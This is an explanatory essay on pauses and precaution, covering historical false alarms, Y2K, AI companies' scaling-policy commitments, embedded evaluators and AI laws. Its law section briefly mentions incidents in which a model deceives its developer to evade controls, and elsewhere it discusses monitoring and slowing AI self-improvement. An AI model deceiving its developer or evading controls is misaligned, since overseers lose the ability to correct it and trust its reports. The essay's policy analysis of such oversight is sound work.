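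A pause does more harm when it covers research on the new encryption as well as the old. Defenders already know enough about RSA and elliptic curves to replace them, but they know less about the replacements. On 30 November, Anthropic published AI-discovered results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's main post-quantum standards. Goldwasser says the new attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size. But Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the mathematics of those standards over the long run, and a serious flaw would do much less damage if found now than after governments had finished installing them. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend hybrid schemes during the transition, which combine old and new methods so that an attacker has to break both.

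The case for a pause is therefore strongest for work on attacks against the old methods and weakest for tests of the new ones. The reported request did not distinguish between them. The reports mentioned no end date, and the NSA was already considering longer-lasting controls. According to Reuters, these would require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking work, limit how commercial users could use AI to find weaknesses in encryption, and let the NSA see significant findings first. If officials kept the pause until the old encryption was gone, it could last into the 2030s.

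## How often early action was a false alarm

Five cases are too few to show how often early restrictions turn out to be unnecessary, and it is too soon to judge the encryption deadlines. Some researchers have collected larger sets of cases. The best known is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second volume of a project whose first volume appeared in 2001. For the first volume, researchers chose hazards to workers, the public and the environment, and asked whether people could have acted early enough to prevent the harm.

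Every case in the 2001 volume was a missed threat. The editors also invited industry representatives to submit false alarms, but received no suitable examples. The volume can therefore show how officials ignored good warnings, but not how many other warnings were wrong.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from four publications.

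A case qualified only if authorities had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's updated account in the agency's second volume, gives a verdict on every case.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
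| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy carried risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

One of the four false alarms was about a crop disease. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected the disease to return. The disease returned but did far less damage than before, probably because the weather had changed. Another was about the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats. US officials required warning labels on it in 1977, but scientists now generally agree that it does not cause bladder cancer in people.

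In the third case, US regulators were reluctant to approve irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects in food. They withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after studies found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They did not allow irradiated spices until 1983, and by then the World Health Organization had concluded that irradiated food was safe to eat.

Swine flu was the only one of the four known to have killed anyone. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The flu never came back, but about 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve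 disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths.

One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control thought too many people would fall ill while the doses were being distributed. He had some reason to worry, because in 1957 health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before large outbreaks began. With hindsight the stockpile was the better choice, but Hansen and Tickner doubt anyone could have known this at the time.

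### What the count leaves out

Four of the 88 cases, less than 5 per cent, were false alarms. Because the 88 cases are accusations, this figure measures how often the critics of regulation could prove their point under a strict definition, not how often early action turns out to be a false alarm. Among the 32 cases that were either real risks or false alarms, the share is one in eight. Another 32 cases are unsettled, and any of them might turn out to be a false alarm if regulators acted on it.

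In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that many of the "real" risks were never shown to be real. Regulators often assume the worst about a chemical as a precaution, and Cox complains that the 2007 review treated such assumptions as facts. For example, the review counted guesses about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. It therefore required stronger evidence to classify a case as a false alarm than to classify it as a real risk.

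Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify the cases differently, but they still conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their review shows that critics had inflated their lists of false alarms by including acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, which were real problems. It provides much weaker evidence about how common false alarms are.

### Judging a threat that never arrived

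Successful prevention looks much like a false alarm. Suppose officials think a threat has a 50 per cent chance of being real, and they take a measure with a 90 per cent chance of preventing the disaster if the threat is real. If no disaster follows, the chance that the threat was real falls only to about 47 per cent, because that outcome was likely either way.

A neighbouring country that took no precautions would be much more informative. If a real threat would have had a 90 per cent chance of striking it, and nothing happened there either, the chance that the threat was real drops to about 8 per cent. Arguments about prevented threats therefore usually focus on whoever did not prepare, but it is difficult to find a neighbour that was really unprotected.

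The year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K, is the best-documented argument of this kind, although it is not among the 88 cases, which all concern health and the environment. Programmers had long saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900 and get a customer's age or a card's expiry date wrong. People feared that many systems would fail at once on 1 January 2000.

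Americans spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem, of which the federal government spent about $8.5 billion, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), Thomas gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion for worldwide spending but warns that the evidence is poor. Some of this money merely replaced old equipment earlier than planned.

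Very little went badly wrong. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, rejected credit cards and a video shop that charged a customer for a hundred years' rental. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In the most serious British failure, discovered only later, a hospital computer system miscalculated women's ages, so laboratories gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

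Some millennium bug faults were real, though the computer scientist Anthony Finkelstein compared the self-congratulation afterwards to that of a man who sells tiger repellent in a London suburb and points out that no customer has been hurt (BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*). When a Swedish nuclear operator set its computers' clocks forward in 1998 as a test, the reactor shut down. Engineers also found that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.

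### Countries and firms that spent little

The economist John Quiggin said before 2000 that the Y2K problem was exaggerated. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money was wasted and that organisations should have fixed a few critical systems in advance and repaired the rest only when they failed. His main evidence is that the places and firms that prepared least suffered no serious disruption. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a British business group told travellers to stay away from the country around New Year. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and many small American firms were also unready.

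These neighbours were better protected than they looked. Thomas cites estimates that spending per telephone line in 1999, a rough measure of preparation, was about $195 in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. Late starters also benefited from other people's work. Suppliers had already corrected their products, multinational companies had repaired their local plants, and automated tools had cut the cost of fixing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few cents. Thomas is not neutral either, since he ran the accounting firm Deloitte's international Y2K services.

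Quiggin reasonably replies that if people had to check vast numbers of individual devices, as officials had said, Italy could not have escaped the danger by borrowing American software tools. If borrowing did work, Australia could have waited and borrowed too. The Senate committee's own explanation partly supports him. The committee reported that unprepared countries had managed by switching to manual operation and keeping extra staff on hand, which is close to repairing things when they fail.

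The comparison therefore suggests that the last part of the spending achieved little, especially on systems whose errors a clerk could correct the next morning. It does not show that the first part was wasted, or that reactors and missiles would have been safe without it. Missing reports also make the comparison harder. The committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries.

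Evidence that the threat was smaller than forecast arrived before the deadline. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into machinery to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 found a failure rate of 0.001 per cent. Quiggin adds that consultants had expected about a third of all Y2K failures to occur during 1999, yet no critical system was reported to have failed. By then it was too late to save most of the money. The research firm IDC estimated American spending in 1999 at $34 billion, and Fox Business' *Y2K* cites IDC's later estimate of $134 billion for all the preparations.

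Few people had a reason to ask whether the repairs could stop. Quiggin notes that a manager who recommended waiting risked blame and lawsuits if anything broke, while one who overspent could credit the quiet New Year to the repairs. He found no serious official comparison of costs and benefits afterwards in Australia or the United States. Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, noted the same lack of evaluation, and added that the companies and governments behind the effort routinely opposed precaution against environmental dangers such as global warming.

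### Technologies that people held back

People could at least try to add up what was spent on Y2K. When a restriction keeps a technology from being used, the main loss is whatever people would have gained from it, and there are no spending records to show how much that was. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, wrote case studies of three technologies that people held back despite apparently strong reasons to use them. His colleague Korzekwa summarises the studies.

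One is geoengineering, here meaning spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Korzekwa roughly estimates that it would bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and campaigners have largely prevented experiments, partly because nobody has shown the technique to be safe, which is hard to do without experiments. Another is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one for Covid-19 took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. The third is nuclear power, where Korzekwa blames safety rules for a tenfold rise in American construction costs.

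He attributes the restraint mainly to social norms, which were strongest when regulators could enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have been fined and would also have lost its standing among doctors. Scientists had the most influence while a field was young and small. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

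Regulators get blamed for approving something that goes wrong, but rarely for refusing something that would have gone well. Korzekwa thinks this incentive helps explain how they could turn down benefits worth many billions.

He mainly doubts that anyone was really tempted to pursue these technologies. A cooler planet and cleaner air from nuclear power benefit everybody a little, so no company could have collected most of their value. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create. AI Impacts also chose these technologies because people had held them back, so its sample can't be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds.

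In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with four technologies that people have already tried to govern. The comparison covers, among other things, how dangerous each technology was and whether it depended on physical things that governments could control.

| Technology | Serious safety or security risk | Controllable physical assets | What happened |
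|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Ten states have acquired weapons, fewer than expected |
| Internet | Not foreseen at the start | Yes | Governments funded it, then left it largely to private bodies |
| Encryption | Yes | No | US export controls slowed its spread but did not stop determined users |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | Yes | Scientists observed the 1970s pause but later disagreed about one on editing embryos |

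In the nuclear case, too, it is hard to tell a false alarm from a threat that was prevented. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Far fewer did, but he may have overestimated the danger, or the treaties and controls that followed may have averted it.

A restriction can cause harm that stays hidden for decades. Until the late 1990s, for example, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, so engineers wrote deliberately weak versions into international standards. In 2023, researchers were still finding security holes that this practice had left, including in radio systems used by emergency services.

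Vermeer thinks the nuclear model could suit AI if dangerous systems need scarce hardware that governments can monitor, and if countries agree on the danger. If anyone can build such systems on ordinary computers, he recommends something closer to the shared norms of genetic engineering, and warns against relying on controls over software. He also expects a moratorium on AI research to fail unless people first agree about the risks, as they did at Asilomar. Korzekwa adds that the danger from most past technologies grew with the amount in use, but a single AI system might threaten everyone. In that case, controls as good as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

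### Late action and uncounted costs

People who think harm usually comes from acting late can point to how few false alarms have been found. Industry offered the European editors no suitable example, and a review of the critics' own lists confirmed only four. The losses from those four were mostly financial, and alternatives such as better hygiene in food factories reduced them. Hansen and Tickner also explain why agencies would tend to act late. An agency that admits a danger has to do something about it, the industry concerned may fight back, and American courts and procedures slow new rules.

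People who think that the harms of restriction are undercounted can reply that the search was bound to miss the most damaging false alarms. A case counted as a false alarm only if strong evidence of safety emerged later, and a restriction can prevent anyone from gathering that evidence. Even if the fears about geoengineering are mistaken, the case could stay "unsettled" for as long as the experiments remain off limits. Strong evidence did emerge that food irradiation is safe, but nobody has a complete estimate of the losses caused by the delay. Nobody can identify the people who would have lived if a vaccine had come a month sooner, whereas the swine flu programme led to more than 4,100 lawsuits.

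The two sides also disagree about which way officials lean. Hansen and Tickner describe agencies that are reluctant to act, while Korzekwa describes regulators who are reluctant to approve. Both can be right, because the effect of doing nothing depends on whether an activity needs permission to start. Asbestos was already on sale, so official inaction let the harm continue, whereas a vaccine trial cannot begin until officials approve it.

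## AI companies' promises to pause

A promise to slow down is harder to keep in the AI industry than in most fields, because a company that keeps it may lose customers, staff and investors to rivals that made no such promise. The first prominent request for such a promise came on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the main developers did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

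No major company announced a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5, but complained that the letter lacked technical detail. In July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, and Anthropic released a new model. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter, whereas the biologists who signed the Berg letter in 1974 offered to give up experiments of their own.

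Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the request came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that nobody could have used the extra time well, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any serious degree. He says studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In terms of the earlier worked example, he thinks q, the chance that a pause reveals the truth, was close to zero. This is a fair objection to a pause for alignment research (research on making AI systems act as people intend), but a weaker one to a pause for other purposes. Companies could have used the six months to improve their security, and governments could have drafted laws, without a more capable model to study.

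### How an if-then commitment works

A company can make an if-then commitment without deciding whether to pause now. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the general form in a 2024 essay: if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place, and it will delay development or release if they are not ready. His main example was a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure users could not easily get that help from it.

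Karnofsky hoped that people who disagreed about when such a model would arrive, or whether it ever would, could agree on this kind of promise. If the capability never appears, the company has spent money on tests and preparations but has not held back any model. Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic, the leading example of a company making such a promise, and he joined the company in 2025.

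Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, based on the graded containment used in biology laboratories. Models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if, among other things, it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks.

Tests were supposed to give a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic promised to run them each time a model's effective compute (the computation used to train it, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the warning line so that a model at the line would need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. A model just below the line at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be short of the danger level.

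If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to meet the level 3 standard, which meant protecting the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and preventing users from misusing it. Anthropic promised to stop if these safeguards were not ready. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before the next level.

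The weak point of Anthropic's promise was that the company set the threshold, ran the test, judged the result and could rewrite the policy. DuPont had kept similar control over its 1974 promise to stop making CFCs.

Governments then asked other companies for the same kind of promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counts twelve companies with published policies, so at least eight of the twenty had not published one. The Seoul commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them.

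### What happened as the thresholds came closer

The if-then mechanism worked at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. It had prepared the safeguards in time, so it did not need to pause. But it met its commitment partly by weakening it. Eight days before the release, it amended the policy so that the level 3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model's weights.

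Exceptions for competition also became broader. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

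Other companies wrote similar clauses. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Meta's test, in a framework from the same month, was whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model might pass if a rival's product already offered the same help.

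Each clause is reasonable for a company considering only its own contribution to the risk. If a dangerous model is already available everywhere, withholding a second one protects few people. But together, the clauses let the least careful developer weaken everyone's safeguards, including those of companies that would have preferred to keep them. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, used trade bans to penalize countries that stayed out.

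### The change of February 2026

Anthropic originally said, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026 it dropped its promise to do so regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. On its own, the company will publish a safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of some of them.

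Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay, in an appendix about competitors that it kept when it revised the policy in April. If the company has a significant lead but no strong argument that it can contain the risk of catastrophe, it will delay development and deployment as needed. The delay ends when it has such an argument or no longer has the lead. Anthropic has less reason to break this promise than the old one, because keeping it should not make the company lose first place. But because the promise depends on a lead, the delay could be very short in a close race, and the promise might not apply at all when two companies are level.

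Anthropic (2026) said that it was keeping what had worked in the policy and fixing its shortcomings. One problem was that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, as with Opus 4. Anthropic also saw competition as a problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes this passage and reports Anthropic's explanation that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

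Semafor reported that an Anthropic board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he expected to change his mind. Anthropic made its promise when a pause seemed remote and withdrew it when a pause seemed more likely, as the theory of time inconsistency predicts. Nothing outside the company held it to the promise. By May 2026 Anthropic had issued eight versions of the policy in less than three years.

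Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force for most of 2025, a model that dramatically accelerated the company's research would have required security strong enough to stop governments from stealing it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). By then, the new policy let the company choose how to respond.

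### Whether a lone pause would help

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the industry closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Many expected the company to keep making some effort, but only where it did not interfere with business. Mowshowitz also asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not, and expected no help from the US government.

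Anthropic's argument that a lone pause would hand the lead to less careful developers depends on how long the pause lasts. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would end up three months behind after a six-month pause, but would still be about six weeks ahead after a six-week pause. The argument is therefore strong against an open-ended pause, which the old policy could have required, but much weaker against a short one.

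When Anthropic made the promise in 2023, OpenAI and Google were already strong competitors, so it could have foreseen the danger of pausing alone. It had hoped that others would share its view of the risks, but it did not make the promise conditional on that. If it had openly promised to pause only if its main rivals did too, the promise would have sounded weaker, but the company would have had less reason to withdraw it.

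Amodei defends the broader strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top" by showing that responsible practices are possible. He also says that when recruits turn down other companies and tell them they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, those companies soon take more interest in it. The spread of safety policies after 2023 gives his argument some support, and GovAI notes that such policies later served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

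Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field, but he says the strategy works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that if a company can improve its rivals' behaviour from second place, wanting to improve it is a poor reason to race for first. He also considers Anthropic's "top" far too low to justify the race.

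### Letting outsiders check

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access to the company, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and called their access the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

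The company acted on this quickly. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Its six members could publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But the company could require them to remove certain sensitive findings, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

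METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) gives METR's central estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers can see that conclusion but have to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

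Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. METR had itself disclosed the social ties, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted staff from AI laboratories. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

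The criticism about authority is the most serious. A bank cannot expel its supervisor, who has legal powers to demand changes, whereas METR can only publish. Publishing still has some value, because an outsider who loses access can tell people about it, and METR had already shown some willingness to challenge the company's account. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

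Another difficulty is that Anthropic pays its own evaluator. It also hired the consultancy Accenture to provide embedded evaluators, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

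### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should then check it independently, and a committee of independent board members should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

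The accord covers more of the industry than Anthropic's own promises do, and an outsider can at least ask whether each company has appointed an auditor. But the companies promise only inspections, and the accord sets no threshold at which a company must stop. Each auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

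### A two-week wait and a six-week delay

In his November essay, Amodei announced two steps that slow Anthropic down. The company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the wait experimental and a small first step towards preventing AI from improving itself without human guidance. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will use the time to protect the weights better and improve the models' alignment.

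Anthropic had given up binding itself in February, so its decision to delay in November was voluntary. It acted early, without a security incident or a threshold in its policy prompting the delay. The company will also decide when the delay ends, and will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

| Promise | How someone could catch a breach | What the company still decides |
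|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators report that they have lost access | What they must redact, and whether they stay |
| White House Accord | A company has no outside auditor | How strict its controls are |
| 14-day wait | Evaluators or staff see researchers using the model too soon | Which models "advance the frontier" |
| Pretraining delay | Evaluators or staff see training start before January | Whether its safeguards are good enough to start |

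The wait and the delay are easier to check than the 2023 promise because they depend on dates, not on a judgement of how dangerous a model is. But people outside Anthropic cannot see when a training run starts, so they have to rely on the embedded evaluators or employees who speak out. People could also dispute when training has finished under the 14-day rule, since researchers could use an earlier version of a model while the final one is still in training.

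Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He estimated that they are also rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Constantin reports that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

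Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent that day, although other news may have contributed. The company had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. Its rivals had made no matching promise to delay their own training. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had attributed part of its Gemini models' recent progress to AI's help in improving AI.

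## Laws and bills to restrict or slow AI

An AI company cannot rewrite a law as it can its own safety policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders in September that the companies' voluntary agreements would fall short without binding federal standards. Congress had not passed any such standards by 5 December 2026. The European Union and California have laws in force for the most capable models. These laws mostly require developers to assess risks, publish plans and report accidents, and neither limits how fast AI improves.

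| Measure | What starts it | What ends it | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the largest models | Training takes more than 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission accepts that the model poses no systemic risk, or changes the threshold | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Training takes more than 10²⁶ operations | A change in the law | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar bill, ban on superintelligence | The bill becomes law | Nothing, since the ban is permanent | No |
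| Sanders–Casar bill, pause on advanced AI | The bill becomes law | A new department issues safety rules | No |
| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | The regulator approves that model | No |
| SAFE AI Act draft, testing | A developer wants to use or release a frontier model | The model meets government standards | No |
| FRONTIER Act of July 2026, emergency order | Officials find an imminent catastrophic risk | The risk passes, or a court overturns the order | No |
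| Amodei's proposed wait | A company trains a much stronger model | 60 to 90 days pass | No |

### What a compute threshold measures

The EU and California decide which models to regulate by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. During training, a program works through text in short pieces called tokens and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters. The number of operations is roughly

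6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on the same data would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ and cross it. California's threshold is 10²⁶, ten times the EU's.

Compute is a convenient trigger because developers have to plan it before training begins, so officials can identify a model before anyone knows what it can do. But the link between a model's training compute and its danger changes over time, so a fixed threshold can both miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁵ next year and about 3 × 10²⁴ the year after, well below the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, as companies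 build larger data centres, models far less capable than the leading ones exceed the threshold.

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. A model that can reason for hours may solve problems that it can't solve when it has to reply at once. A small model can also learn by imitating a larger one, which gives it some of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the training compute.

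Lawmakers have partly allowed for this. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law and can add a model that falls below it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it should not be included. California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with tiers based on spending, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

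### What the laws in force require

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models above the threshold must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and ComplexDiscovery reports that the EU's AI Office was due to gain its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now ask developers to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine those that refuse. Europe therefore has a standby measure for frontier AI, but it covers only the European market, so an American company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep using it at home to build the next one.

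California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing such risks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Anthropic's original promise to pause carried no such outside penalty. But a company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change, so the state can enforce only the current version.

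California chose this approach after a stronger bill, SB 1047, failed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. This is easier to agree on than limits, because a company can publish a framework without giving up a model.

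The definition of an incident determines whether a report can serve as a warning. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares California's and New York's laws with an early federal draft, the Great American AI Act. The state laws generally count an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. The federal draft did not require harm but left out deception. A rule that covered both near misses and deception would give officials more notice than either the state laws or the federal draft.

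### Europe postpones its deadlines

The AI Act also sets rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, whatever the size of the model, but the EU postponed these rules before they took effect. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and migration, the EU moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

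Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties began. That is a sensible reason for the delay, since a company cannot easily show that it meets a requirement nobody has spelled out. But companies that prepared on time paid for it early, while those that waited got up to 16 more months. Some may now expect the next deadline to move too, as the owners of German reactors reportedly expected a later government to relax the limits on the reactors.

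The Commission had first proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. That would have given companies less reason to hope that the standards stayed unfinished. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. The EU did not postpone the duties on the largest models, so the delay is better evidence about deadlines that depend on unfinished technical work than about Europe's resolve to regulate frontier AI.

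### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest American measure. Their bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing such systems and get approval before releasing them to the public.

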